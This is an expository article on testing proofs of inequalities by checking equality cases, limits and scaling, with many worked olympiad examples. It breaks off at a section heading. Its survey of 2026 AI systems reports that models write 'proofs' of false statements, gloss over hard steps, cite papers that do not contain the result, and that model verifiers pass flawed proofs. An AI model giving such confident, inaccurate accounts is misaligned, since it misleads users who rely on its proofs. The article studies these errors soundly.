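# Testing AI-generated proofs of inequalities with equality cases and limits

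## Inequality proofs and two ways to find an error in one

An inequality is a statement that one quantity is never smaller than another. Mathematicians use inequalities throughout analysis, probability, optimisation and the theory of algorithms, usually to bound something they cannot compute exactly by something they can. An inequality nearly always covers infinitely many cases, so it needs a proof, because nobody can check every case individually. Language models now write such proofs in large numbers, and some contain errors that are hard to spot by reading. A quick way to expose a wrong proof is often a spot check, which tests a claimed statement at a few well-chosen values, or in a limit where a variable becomes very small or very large, without following the proof.

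### The parts of an inequality proof

The smallest useful example concerns two non-negative numbers a and b:

a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

The two-line proof starts from the fact that the square of a real number is never negative, so (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. Expanding the square gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, and moving the middle term to the other side gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab). Halving both sides gives the two-variable case of the AM-GM inequality, in which the arithmetic mean (a + b)/2 is at least the geometric mean √(ab).

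The domain of an inequality is the set of values it covers, which here is all pairs of non-negative numbers. If a and b are both −1, the left side is −2 and the right side is 2, so the inequality fails. This does not disprove the theorem, because a counterexample must satisfy the hypotheses as well as violate the claimed inequality, and the pair (−1, −1) is outside the domain.

An equality case is a point in the domain where the two sides are equal. The proof above gives all of them, because the difference between the sides is (√a − √b)², which is zero only when a = b. For example, both sides are 6 when a = b = 3, but they are 5 and 4 when a = 1 and b = 4.

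Equality cases also show whether the constant 2 can be increased. If a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for a constant C, then setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so no constant above 2 works. The proof shows that 2 does work, so 2 is the sharp constant, meaning the best constant for which the inequality holds. The inequality with 1.9 in place of 2 is also true, but weaker.

Longer proofs rarely get from one side to the other in a single step. They pass through intermediate expressions, A ≥ M₁ ≥ M₂ ≥ B, and a proof of this form is a chain, with each single inequality in it a link. For positive a and b the example extends to a short chain:

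a + b ≥ 2√(ab) ≥ 4ab/(a + b).

The first link is the inequality already proved, and multiplying it by the positive factor 2√(ab)/(a + b) gives the second. With a = 1 and b = 4, the chain reads 5 ≥ 4 ≥ 3.2. Writing advice on the website of MIT's mathematics department recommends stringing equalities and inequalities together in this way, since every reader understands transitivity (if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z). A chain also makes errors easier to find, because each link is a complete inequality that a reader can test separately.

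### Local and global errors

*Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, an essay on Gwern.net, finds little evidence beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong. Terence Tao's short essay *On "local" and "global" errors in mathematical papers, and how to detect them*, which appears in Nagoya University's *Links to Tao’s blog articles* (2018), divides such mistakes into two kinds. A local error is an invalid step at an identifiable place in a proof. A global error is a false consequence of the argument, which shows that some step is invalid but not which one.

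A small invented proof contains both. Take the claim that, for non-negative a and b,

a + b ≥ √(2(a² + b²)),

and the following argument for it. Since (a − b)² ≥ 0, we have 2ab ≥ a² + b². Adding a² + b² to both sides gives (a + b)² ≥ 2(a² + b²). Taking square roots gives the claim.

A reader who checks the proof line by line will find the local error at the start. Expanding (a − b)² ≥ 0 gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the reverse of the line as written. The algebra after that line is correct. The reader can also find a global error without reading the proof by substituting a = 1 and b = 0 into the claim, which gives 1 on the left and √2, about 1.41, on the right.

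A counterexample to the conclusion is more decisive than a bad step. A bad step shows only that this argument fails. The theorem may still be true, and the author may be able to replace the step with a valid one. A counterexample rules out every possible repair, because valid steps from true hypotheses lead only to true conclusions. In the invented proof, correcting the first line produces a proof of the opposite inequality, √(2(a² + b²)) ≥ a + b.

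Checking a proof line by line takes more effort the longer the proof is, and in a long research paper the bad step may be in a lemma that only a few specialists can follow. The effort of evaluating the final claim depends on how complicated the claim is, however long the proof. But a counterexample to the claim doesn't show where the proof went wrong, so an author who hopes to salvage a weaker theorem still has to find the error.

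When a proof is a chain of inequalities, numbers that refute the conclusion will often locate the error too. If the two ends of the chain are in the wrong order at some point, at least one link must fail there, and substituting the point into each link in turn will find it. The invented proof is simple enough for this to work as well. At a = 1 and b = 0, its first line becomes 0 ≥ 1, which is false. A link can also fail at a point where the conclusion is true, in which case the test refutes the proof but not the theorem.

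Tao adds that heuristics make global errors even easier to find. Someone building a proof must justify every step, but someone testing for errors can reason loosely about where to look. In the false claim above, when a is very large and b is tiny, b hardly matters, so the left side is about a and the right side about 1.41a. This reasoning is not rigorous enough for a proof, but it suggests an exact check at a = 1000 and b = 1. There the left side is 1001 and the right side is roughly 1414, which refutes the claim.

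### What a failed case settles and a passed case does not

An inequality must hold at every point of its domain to be true, so a single failure disproves it. Points where it holds are much weaker evidence, because an inequality can hold at infinitely many points and still be false. The false claim above holds whenever a = b, since both sides then equal 2a. Someone who tested it at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (7, 7) would find equality each time, and might even take this as a sign that the constant is sharp.

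An apparent failure counts only if the point lies in the domain, which (−1, −1) did not in the first example, and the arithmetic is reliable. Rounding is a particular risk near an equality case, where the true difference is zero or close to it and a computer using rounded decimals can return a tiny negative number. Exact fractions remove this doubt, as does a failure much larger than the rounding error.

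There is no good general figure for how often a false inequality fails at a point that someone can readily find, but *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) provides useful evidence. It is a collection of false theorems meant to look plausible. The researchers took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model alter each one into a false statement, using the official solution as a guide. A medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) then refined the results and discarded those that were too easy to see through. Slightly less than a balanced share of the 504 remaining problems came from algebra. The researchers explain that algebra problems often involve inequalities, and the altered versions are easy to disprove. This is a passing remark about competition problems, not a measurement, but it comes from people who needed false statements that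 would survive inspection.

### Generated proofs in late 2026

Experienced mathematicians often sense that an argument is wrong before they can say why. Terence Tao has called this sense a "metaphorical mathematical smell". The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports a June 2025 podcast interview in which he said that models lacked it and that it was unclear how to give it to them. He said that their flawed proofs often looked perfect on the surface, and that the errors were subtle but, once found, "really stupid" and of a kind no human would have made.

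The models have improved since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 edition. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to experiment with them after the olympiad results of summer 2025, and soon used them to prove new results.

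The IMO of July 2026 gives the clearest public measure, since its official graders marked some of the machine entries. It sets six problems worth seven points each. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry from the chip company NVIDIA, which worked in ordinary mathematical prose without proof-checking software or other outside tools. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). The best machine results a year earlier were the 35 points that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless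 score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Press reports of four more perfect scores deserve less weight, because those scores came from an investor's private experiment in which AI agents did the marking. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) made this distinction, but most coverage did not.

Two further studies of the same six problems used stricter standards. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave seven points for a complete argument and none if any essential step lacked a proof. It tested five models in two agent programs, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both. The models it classes as below the frontier never solved Problem 3 in a total of eighteen runs. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system that solved formal versions of all six problems, once with GPT-5.6 and once with the open model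 Kimi K3. The strongest systems of late 2026 therefore write correct proofs at school-olympiad level most of the time.

Research mathematics is harder to assess. In May and June 2026, the First Proof project gave ten unpublished research problems to four publicly available systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten. The referees noticed that the solutions often treated the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the most difficult steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. Tao had described much the same problem that March. According to the summary of his view in OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), AI can produce arguments that look polished but hide the weak step.

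Models also still produce "proofs" of false statements. In the *BrokenMath* tests, GPT-5, the best model there, gave arguments for 29% of the false statements. On the proof-style problems, its rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original, correct problem and 47.7% when it could not. Users most need help with problems in the second group. Dekoninck and colleagues later ran a similar test with statements altered from the abstracts of recent research papers. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72% of cases, but the next-best model did so in only 38%, and many did so in less than 20%. Newer models may well do better. Even for true statements, a gap remains between right answers and valid proofs.

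Experts cannot read every AI-generated proof. First Proof needed about thirty referees for 39 solutions of at most twelve pages each. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* reports that it has since retracted some of them because of mistakes. The same commentary describes a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, announced in November, that runs to roughly 250,000 pages. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that people will not be able to keep up with the work of separating sound results from the rest. The paper is a polemic, but these figures support its argument as far as reading time is concerned.

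Having models read the proofs helps, but models tend to miss the same things. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* found that every model consulted made the same subtle mistake in the writer's own field. Moshkov and colleagues had this problem at the IMO, where their own verifier and a separate jury of three models from other companies both gave their entry about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The extra points came from the two problems on which the official graders had given one point each.

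Their audit of the verifier contains an even plainer case. On a development set of thirty problems, the system accepted a proof only if all sixteen separate model judgments gave it full marks. Twenty-five proofs passed, and the outside jury also gave full marks to 23 of them. One of the other two lost a point over a formality. The last received zero because of a local error, an invalid step about permuting columns, although it had been rated complete and correct in all sixteen judgments and in eight more by a third version of the model. The proof concluded by naming an optimum, which amounts to an inequality because it asserts that nothing does better, and one explicit counterexample was enough to refute it.

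## Checking the equality case

An equality case is the most useful place to test a proof of an inequality. The two sides are equal there, so every step in a correct chain of inequalities must hold with equality. This makes it a stricter test than a point where the two sides differ, since a correct chain can include strict inequalities at such a point.

### The rule for chains

Suppose a proof of A ≥ B uses the chain A ≥ M₁ ≥ M₂ ≥ B, and that A and B both equal some number v at a point of the domain. If every link is true, then at that point

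v ≥ M₁ ≥ M₂ ≥ v.

M₁ and M₂ are each at least v and at most v, so both equal v. The same argument works for a chain of any length, so in a correct chain, every link is an equality wherever the conclusion is one.

Applying the rule means evaluating each intermediate expression at the equality case. Any value other than v means some link is false. If an expression is below v, a false link comes after it, because the chain must end at v and its values can never rise. If an expression is above v, a false link comes before it.

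A training handout, Singapore IMO Training's *Heuristics for Inequalities* (2021), has a good example. For positive x, y and z with product 1, the task is to prove

x³/((1+y)(1+z)) + y³/((1+z)(1+x)) + z³/((1+x)(1+y)) ≥ 3/4.

Both sides are 3/4 at (1, 1, 1). A natural way to remove the denominators is to apply AM-GM to three numbers, the first fraction together with 1 + y and 1 + z:

x³/((1+y)(1+z)) + (1+y) + (1+z) ≥ 3x.

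This inequality is true, and adding it to the matching inequalities for the other two fractions shows that the original sum is at least x + y + z − 6. The proof would then need x + y + z − 6 ≥ 3/4, but the left side is −3 at (1, 1, 1), so no later step can complete the proof.

The proof went wrong because AM-GM is an equality only when all the numbers are equal, and at (1, 1, 1) the three numbers here are 1/4, 2 and 2. Replacing 1 + y and 1 + z with (1 + y)/8 and (1 + z)/8 makes all three equal to 1/4. The right side becomes 3x/4, and adding the three inequalities now gives the lower bound (x + y + z)/2 − 3/4. This is exactly 3/4 at (1, 1, 1), as the rule requires. Since xyz = 1, AM-GM also gives x + y + z ≥ 3, which completes the proof. *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (Wei, Sun and Wang, 2024) describes a proof-search program that applies the same check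 after each step.

The rule needs an equality case. If the claimed bound is weaker than the best one, the two sides may never be equal, and then the links between them can be loose. Singapore IMO Training warns that this style of reasoning is a poor guide to such problems.

### Finding the equality cases

When swapping the variables leaves an inequality unchanged, a good first guess for the equality case is that all the variables are equal. This guess is often right, and checking it takes one substitution.

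The proof itself is another source of candidates, since each standard theorem has a known equality condition. The second problem of the 1999 IMO shows how to combine them. For three variables, it asks for the smallest C such that all non-negative a, b and c satisfy

ab(a² + b²) + bc(b² + c²) + ca(c² + a²) ≤ C(a + b + c)⁴.

The web page *IMO 1999* gives a short solution by a member of the Chinese team. Write S for a² + b² + c² and Q for ab + bc + ca, so that (a + b + c)² = S + 2Q. Then

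(a + b + c)⁴ = (S + 2Q)² ≥ 8SQ ≥ 8[ab(a² + b²) + bc(b² + c²) + ca(c² + a²)].

The step to 8SQ applies AM-GM to S and 2Q, with equality when S = 2Q. The last step drops the term 8abc(a + b + c), so equality holds there only when at least one variable is zero. Setting c = 0 turns S = 2Q into a² + b² = 2ab, which means a = b. The answer is therefore C = 1/8, with equality at (1, 1, 0) and its multiples and rearrangements. The three expressions in the chain are all 16 at (1, 1, 0). At (1, 1, 1), the obvious guess for the equality case, they are 81, 72 and 48, so equality does not hold.

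If there is no proof to read the equality conditions from, calculus can supply candidates. Lagrange multipliers are the standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a function f when the variables must satisfy g = c. If f reaches such a value at a point inside the domain, its partial derivatives there are proportional to those of g, provided that those of g are not all zero. When the constraint fixes the sum of the variables, all the partial derivatives of f are equal at that point.

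Evan Chen's *Lagrange Murderpliers Done Correctly* (2014), written for olympiad students, explains gaps in the method of Lagrange multipliers. The candidates the method finds may be neither maxima nor minima. It doesn't cover the boundary of the domain, such as points where a variable is zero, so the boundary needs a separate check. If the domain isn't closed and bounded, or f isn't continuous, there may be no maximum.

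One of his examples shows why the boundary matters. For non-negative a, b and c with a² + b² + c² + abc = 4, the claim is that ab + bc + ca − abc ≤ 2. Lagrange multipliers give two kinds of interior candidate: (1, 1, 1), where the expression equals 2, and approximately (1.281, 1.281, 0.360), where it is about 1.972, close enough to 2 that a rough numerical search might report an equality case. On the boundary c = 0, the constraint becomes a² + b² = 4 and the claim becomes ab ≤ 2, with equality at a = b = √2. Every link in a correct chain must therefore be an equality at both (1, 1, 1) and (√2, √2, 0). A link that is an equality only when a = b = c would pass this check at the first point but fail at the second.

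### Equality conditions that conflict

Every link in a chain can be true without the final bound being the best possible. Suppose a and b are positive with a + b = 1, and the problem is to find the minimum of (a + 1/a)(b + 1/b). AM-GM gives a + 1/a ≥ 2 and b + 1/b ≥ 2, and multiplying these gives

(a + 1/a)(b + 1/b) ≥ 4.

This proof of the inequality is valid. But a + 1/a equals 2 only when a = 1, and b + 1/b equals 2 only when b = 1. Then a + b = 2, which contradicts the constraint, so the product is never 4. A solution that ended "hence the minimum is 4" would be wrong only in its last sentence.

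We can find the real minimum by writing p for ab. Expanding the product and using a² + b² = 1 − 2p gives p + 2/p − 2. Since a + b = 1, p is at most 1/4, and the expression decreases as p increases over that range. The minimum is therefore 1/4 + 8 − 2 = 25/4, at a = b = 1/2.

Knowing this point also shows how to repair the AM-GM proof. The numbers a and 1/a are unequal at a = 1/2, but a and 1/(4a) are both 1/2. AM-GM for that pair gives a + 1/(4a) ≥ 1, so a + 1/a ≥ 1 + 3/(4a), and the same holds for b. Multiplying the two bounds and using a + b = 1 gives

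(a + 1/a)(b + 1/b) ≥ 1 + 21/(16ab) ≥ 25/4,

because ab ≤ 1/4. Every link is now an equality at a = b = 1/2.

Using two theorems in succession does no harm when their conditions agree. In a worked problem from University College Dublin, UCD's *Cauchy Inequalities* (2025), four positive numbers x, y, z and w have product 16. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by sums of squares, gives

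x²/(x+y) + y²/(y+z) + z²/(z+w) + w²/(w+x) ≥ (x + y + z + w)/2,

and AM-GM shows that the right side is at least 4. Both steps are equalities only when all four numbers are equal, and (2, 2, 2, 2) satisfies the constraint. All three quantities are 4 there, so 4 really is the minimum.

This check is especially useful when a problem asks for a best constant or a smallest value. The solution must then prove a bound and also either give a point where equality holds or show that the expression gets arbitrarily close to the bound.

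### Strict and non-strict bounds

A single point where A = B disproves the strict inequality A > B. One strict link is enough to make the conclusion of a chain strict. If A > M and M ≥ B everywhere in the domain, then A > B everywhere in the domain. A chain with a strict link is therefore wrong if its two ends are equal anywhere in the domain.

A published solution contains exactly this error. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, introduced IneqMath, a collection of olympiad-style inequality problems. Its first training example asks for the largest constant C such that all real a, b and c satisfy

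√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²) > C.

The printed solution uses Minkowski's inequality, which here means that the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Its claim is that the left side is strictly greater than √(x² + (3−x)²), where x = a + b + c. This square root is at least 3√2/2, which the solution gives as the answer.

At a = b = c = 1/2, each square root on the left is √(1/4 + 1/4) = √2/2, so the left side is exactly 3√2/2, about 2.121, and the inequality with ">" and C = 3√2/2 is false. The rule for chains also shows where the mistake is. Here x = 3/2, so √(x² + (3−x)²) is also 3√2/2, and the step that the solution marks as strict is an equality. The statement of Minkowski's inequality printed beneath the solution has the correct, non-strict sign.

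With the strict sign, the question has no answer. Every constant below 3√2/2 works but 3√2/2 does not, so there is no largest one. With "≥" in place of ">", the answer 3√2/2 is correct, and Sheng and colleagues use "≥" to define the best constant in their general description of the task. The error is small and easy to fix, but it remained in a collection whose training problems human experts had reviewed.

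A strict inequality is correct when its only equality cases lie outside the domain. For positive a and b, (a + b)² > a² + b², because the difference is 2ab. The two sides are equal only if a or b is zero, which the hypothesis excludes. Multiplying the right side by any constant above 1 makes the inequality fail for some positive a and b, because the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as b approaches zero with a fixed.

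### Testing close to an equality case

A false inequality A ≥ B can hold at the equality case and fail right beside it. Let D = A − B. If A ≥ B holds throughout the domain, D is never negative, so any point where D = 0 is a minimum of D. If that point is inside the domain, the slope of D there must be zero, because otherwise D would be negative on one side.

In the claim that x³ + 1 ≥ 2x for positive x, both sides equal 2 at x = 1, but the slope of x³ + 1 − 2x there is 3 − 2 = 1. The difference is increasing as it crosses zero, so the claim should fail just below 1. At x = 0.9, the left side is 1.729 and the right side is 1.8. For the true inequality x³ + 2 ≥ 3x, the difference factors as (x − 1)²(x + 2), so its slope at x = 1 is zero. Singapore IMO Training describes this pattern as a double root: when a polynomial in one variable is never negative but is zero at a point inside its domain,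 the matching factor appears at least twice.

The slope can expose a false link that the values alone do not. For positive a, b and c, Nesbitt's inequality states that

a/(b+c) + b/(c+a) + c/(a+b) ≥ 3/2.

One way to prove it is to choose a power r and show that

a/(b+c) ≥ 3aʳ/(2(aʳ + bʳ + cʳ)),

with similar bounds for the other two fractions. The three bounds always add up to 3/2, whatever r is, and both sides of each are 1/2 when a = b = c = 1. A proof using r = 2 therefore passes the equality test. But at (1.5, 1, 1) the fraction a/(b + c) is 0.75 and its supposed lower bound is about 0.794. To find the right power, set b = c = 1 and clear the denominators, so that the difference becomes 2aʳ⁺¹ + 4a − 6aʳ. Its slope at a = 1 is 6 − 4r, which is zero only when r = 3/2. The handout then proves the bound for that power with AM-GM.

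A zero slope is necessary but not enough, because D could have a maximum at the point instead of a minimum. The next thing to look at is the curvature, which gives the second-order test. Suppose a + b = 2, and consider the claim

a⁴ + b⁴ − 2 ≥ 3.2(a − b)².

At (1, 1) both sides are zero. At (2, 0) the left side is 14 and the right side is 12.8. Someone who checked only the symmetric point and an extreme one would find nothing wrong.

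Near (1, 1), substituting a = 1 + t and b = 1 − t turns the left side into 12t² + 2t⁴ and the right side into 12.8t². The claim fails for small non-zero t because the t⁴ term is negligible and 12 is less than 12.8. At (1.1, 0.9), for example, the left side is 0.1202 and the right side is 0.128. The claim is false for every non-zero t between about −0.63 and 0.63.

The same calculation gives the sharp constant. For t ≠ 0, dividing the left side by (a − b)² = 4t² gives 3 + t²/2. This ratio is always greater than 3 and approaches 3 as t goes to zero, so the inequality is true with 3 in place of 3.2 and false with any larger constant. Testing only points far from equality would have led to a constant that is too large. At (2, 0), for example, the ratio is 3.5.

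A step of 0.1 or 0.01 is usually small enough for a numerical version of this test. Much smaller steps bring back the rounding problem, because the quantities being compared shrink with the square of the step. With a step of t = 10⁻⁸, they are around 10⁻¹⁵.

With several variables, the curvature has to be right in every direction. Kovačec, Kuhlmann and Riener (2011), in *A Note on Extrema of Linear Combinations of Elementary Symmetric Functions*, discuss an error of this kind in a 1987 paper by Foregger. He claimed that, for x + y + z = 5/4 and with x, y and z restricted to certain intervals, the function

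xyz − (xy + xz + yz)/2

has a maximum of −0.1875 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/4). They note that this would contradict the paper's own main theorem, and that numerical experiments also count against it. One substitution settles the matter. The point (0.6, 0.4, 0.25) satisfies all the restrictions, and the function is −0.185 there, which is higher. In the direction (1, 1, −2) the function does fall: at (0.55, 0.55, 0.15) it is about −0.1884. Foregger's point is a saddle, where the function curves up in one direction and down in another, and a test along a single line could easily have supported his claim.

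These tests apply as stated only at interior points of the domain. On the boundary, D may have a non-zero slope at an equality case, as long as it rises in every direction that stays within the domain. For example, x² + x ≥ 0 holds for x ≥ 0, with equality at x = 0, and it would be a mistake to reject it because the slope there is 1.

### Equality cases away from the symmetric point

Consider this claim for non-negative a, b and c with a + b + c = 3:

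a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ 3.

The inequality fails at (2, 1, 0), where the left side is 4, above the claimed bound of 3. The bound looks right because equality holds at (1, 1, 1) and replacing a with b, b with c and c with a leaves the inequality unchanged.

The slopes at (1, 1, 1) give no warning. The partial derivatives of the left side are 2ab + c², 2bc + a² and 2ca + b², which are all 3 there, as Lagrange multipliers require. The curvature gives none either. Write a = 1 + u, b = 1 + v and c = 1 + w, with u + v + w = 0. The second-order terms add up to (u + v + w)², which is zero, leaving

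a²b + b²c + c²a = 3 + u²v + v²w + w²u.

When the second-order terms vanish like this, the third-order terms determine how the expression behaves nearby. They change sign when the direction is reversed, so if they are not zero, the expression goes above 3 on one side and below it on the other. Along the line (1 + t, 1, 1 − t), it equals 3 + t³. At t = 0.1 this gives 3.001, so the claim fails at (1.1, 1, 0.9), and at t = 1 it gives the 4 at (2, 1, 0).

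The correct bound is 4, and the method from Chen's handout proves it. The domain is closed and bounded, so the expression has a maximum. Setting the first two partial derivatives equal gives (a − c)(2b − a − c) = 0, and the other pairs give similar equations. With a + b + c = 3, their only common solution is (1, 1, 1), where the expression equals 3. On the edge c = 0 the expression reduces to a²(3 − a), which has a maximum of 4 at a = 2. The other two edges give the same maximum. Chen lists the inequality as an exercise from the 1999 Canadian olympiad, in the equivalent form with sum 1 and bound 4/27.

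The triple (2, 1, 0) refutes the false claim, but (1, 2, 0) gives only 2. The order matters because the expression is cyclic, meaning it stays the same when all three variables move round one place but can change when two of them swap. A test of a cyclic inequality should therefore include both orders.

The same danger exists when an expression is fully symmetric, meaning that rearranging its variables leaves it unchanged. Kovačec and colleagues credit a referee with the example ab + bc + ca − abc, again with a + b + c = 3. In the notation above, it equals 2 − uvw. Its value is 2 at (1, 1, 1), 1.998 at (0.9, 0.9, 1.2) and 2.002 at (1.1, 1.1, 0.8). The symmetric point is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum, and both "≤ 2" and "≥ 2" are false, even though equality holds there.

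An inequality can also have a symmetric equality case together with another that is very hard to guess. An example from Singapore IMO Training, known as Vasc's inequality, states that all real a, b and c satisfy

(a² + b² + c²)² ≥ 3(a³b + b³c + c³a).

Equality holds when a = b = c, and also when a, b and c are in the ratio sin²(4π/7) : sin²(2π/7) : sin²(π/7), roughly 0.950 : 0.611 : 0.188. The handout says that there are many false proofs of the problem, and that no quick argument by AM-GM or Cauchy-Schwarz will reproduce this second equality case. Its own proof shows that the difference between the two sides is half the sum of the squares of a² − 2ab + bc − c² + ca and the two expressions obtained from it by cyclically permuting the variables.

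A tempting wrong proof inserts 3(a²b² + b²c² + c²a²) between the two sides. The left side is at least this large, and all three expressions equal 9 at (1, 1, 1), so the chain passes at the equality case that everyone would try. At the unusual equality case, both sides are about 1.72 but the middle expression is about 1.15, so the second link, from the middle expression to the right side, is false. A tester can also find this error without knowing the sines, because at (2, 1, 0) the left side is 25, the middle expression is 12 and the right side is 24.

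## Checking limits, scaling and dependence on parameters

Many false inequalities fail most clearly far from any equality case, where one variable is much larger or smaller than the others. In such a limit, a false claim may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so rough arithmetic is enough to refute it, whereas near an equality case it may be wrong by only a fraction of a per cent.

### Comparing leading terms

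Testing an inequality in a limit means sending one variable to zero or infinity with the others held fixed, then comparing how fast the leading term on each side grows or shrinks. The leading term is the one that outweighs all the others on its side in that limit.

Consider this claim for positive a, b and c, where C is some constant:

a² + b² + c² ≤ C(ab + bc + ca).

Suppose a proof claims that a² + b² + c² ≤ C(ab + bc + ca) for some constant C. With C = 1, the two sides are equal whenever a = b = c, so testing those points cannot expose the error. If a = N and b = c = 1, the left side is N² + 2 and the right side is C(2N + 1). The leading terms are N² and 2CN, and N² is larger once N exceeds 2C, so no constant works. With C = 1 and N = 100, the sides are 10,002 and 201. A larger constant only makes the inequality fail at a larger N. With C = 50, it holds at N = 100, where the sides are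 10,002 and 10,050, but fails at N = 101, where they are 10,203 and 10,150. The correct inequality is the reverse with C = 1, a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca.

When both leading terms grow at the same rate, the comparison depends on their coefficients, and if those agree too, on the next terms. One example is the claim that √(n² + n) ≤ n + 0.49 for every positive integer n. Both sides have leading term n, but for large n the left side is close to n + 1/2, so the claim eventually fails. Squaring both sides shows that it holds up to n = 12 and fails from n = 13.

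It is easy to test too few limits. Mahajan's MIT course notes, *Street-Fighting Mathematics* (2008), illustrate this with guesses for the area of an ellipse with half-axes a and b. The guess a³/b correctly goes to zero as a → 0, but it goes to infinity as b → 0, when the area should also go to zero. The guess 2ab passes both tests but fails at a = b, where the ellipse is a circle of area πa². Mahajan therefore tests the ratio a/b at 0, at infinity and at 1. For an inequality, the equivalent is to send each variable to zero and to infinity, and to try the symmetric point.

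The same test works on each link of a chain. For x ≥ 0 it is true that ln(1 + x) ≤ √x, but suppose a proof argues that

ln(1 + x) ≤ x ≤ √x.

Every link holds for x between 0 and 1, but the link from x to √x fails for large x. At x = 100, the three expressions are about 4.6, 100 and 10, so the middle one exceeds the right-hand one.

### The scaling test

An expression is homogeneous of degree p if multiplying all its variables by t multiplies the expression by tᵖ. For example, ab + bc + ca has degree 2 and abc has degree 3. If two homogeneous expressions have different degrees, no constant multiple of one bounds the other on all positive inputs.

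Suppose f and g are positive and homogeneous of degrees p and q. If f ≤ C·g holds everywhere, it holds at every positive multiple of any chosen point. Multiplying the variables by t multiplies f/g by tᵖ⁻ᑫ, which goes to infinity as t → ∞ if p > q, and as t → 0 if p < q. In both cases the ratio eventually exceeds C, so the inequality can hold everywhere only if p = q. For example, abc ≤ C(a² + b² + c²) has degree 3 on the left and 2 on the right. At a = b = c = t it becomes t³ ≤ 3Ct², which fails once t is above 3C.

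A constraint that fixes the scale can make this test raise a false alarm. The previous section's inequality a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ 4 has degree 3 on the left and degree 0 on the right, and at a = b = c = 10 the left side is 3000. The inequality is nevertheless correct, because it assumes a + b + c = 3, and (10, 10, 10) is outside that domain. Before using the test, we can remove the constraint by building it into the formula. Since (a + b + c)/3 equals 1 on the domain, multiplying the right side by its cube changes nothing there and gives

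a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ (4/27)(a + b + c)³.

Both sides now have degree 3, and the inequality holds for all non-negative a, b and c. Constraints such as a ≥ b, or that a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, don't cause the scaling check to flag a correct inequality, because they remain true when all the variables are multiplied by the same positive factor.

Proofs often impose a constraint "without loss of generality". Brilliant's *homogeneity in solving inequalities* explains that a homogeneous inequality often allows this. If both sides have the same degree, rescaling any positive triple to make its sum 3 doesn't affect whether the inequality holds, but the step is invalid if the degrees differ. For example, a² + b² + c² ≥ a + b + c holds when a + b + c = 3 but fails at a = b = c = 1/2, where the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 1.5. A proof that begins by assuming a + b + c = 3 could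 therefore wrongly conclude that the inequality holds for all positive a, b and c, even if every later step is correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs an AI proof checker to report unjustified reductions of this kind, among other errors.

Physicists know the scaling test as dimensional analysis. If every variable is a length, an expression of degree 2 is an area, and an area cannot be compared with a length. Passing the test does not prove a result correct, as UBC's *Dimensional Analysis* points out, but the test catches errors that checking limits misses. For the area under the curve e^(−αx²), Mahajan considers the wrong formula √π/α, which behaves correctly as α → 0 and as α → ∞ and has the right value at α = 1. But raising α from 1 to 4 halves the curve's width at every height, so the area should halve, whereas the formula divides it by four. The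 correct formula is √(π/α).

Language models can make dimensional errors too. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes a program that searches for scaling laws in physics, using a language model to work out each variable's units. An automatic dimension check, followed by a chance to revise, raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini. These are small, older models and the task was not proof-writing, but the pattern suggests the check helps less as models improve.

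Scaling can determine an exponent before anyone has a proof. *Sharp bounds for multilinear curved Kakeya, restriction and oscillatory integral estimates* (2019) studies how much thin tubes of width δ can overlap in d-dimensional space when they come from families that point in very different directions. It measures the overlap by the pth root of an integral of pth powers, and the bound contains the factor δ^(d/p). An example with one tube from each family, all through the origin, shows that this factor cannot be smaller. The tubes meet in a region about δ wide in every direction, so its volume is roughly δᵈ, and the pth root of that is δ^(d/p). The paper notes that scaling alone makes d/p the only possible exponent.

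Sometimes only one side of an inequality changes under a scaling, and the inequality is still true. It is then possible to strengthen it. For two vectors v and w, write ⟨v, w⟩ for their inner product and ‖v‖ for the length of v. Expanding ‖v − w‖² ≥ 0 gives

⟨v, w⟩ ≤ ½‖v‖² + ½‖w‖².

Multiplying v by a positive number λ and dividing w by λ changes the right side but not the left. The inequality must hold for every λ, so it holds for the λ that makes the right side smallest. For non-zero vectors, this is λ = √(‖w‖/‖v‖), which reduces the right side to ‖v‖‖w‖ and gives the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Kun (2013) works through this example and credits Terence Tao with naming the technique "amplification".

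### Constants that must not depend on a parameter

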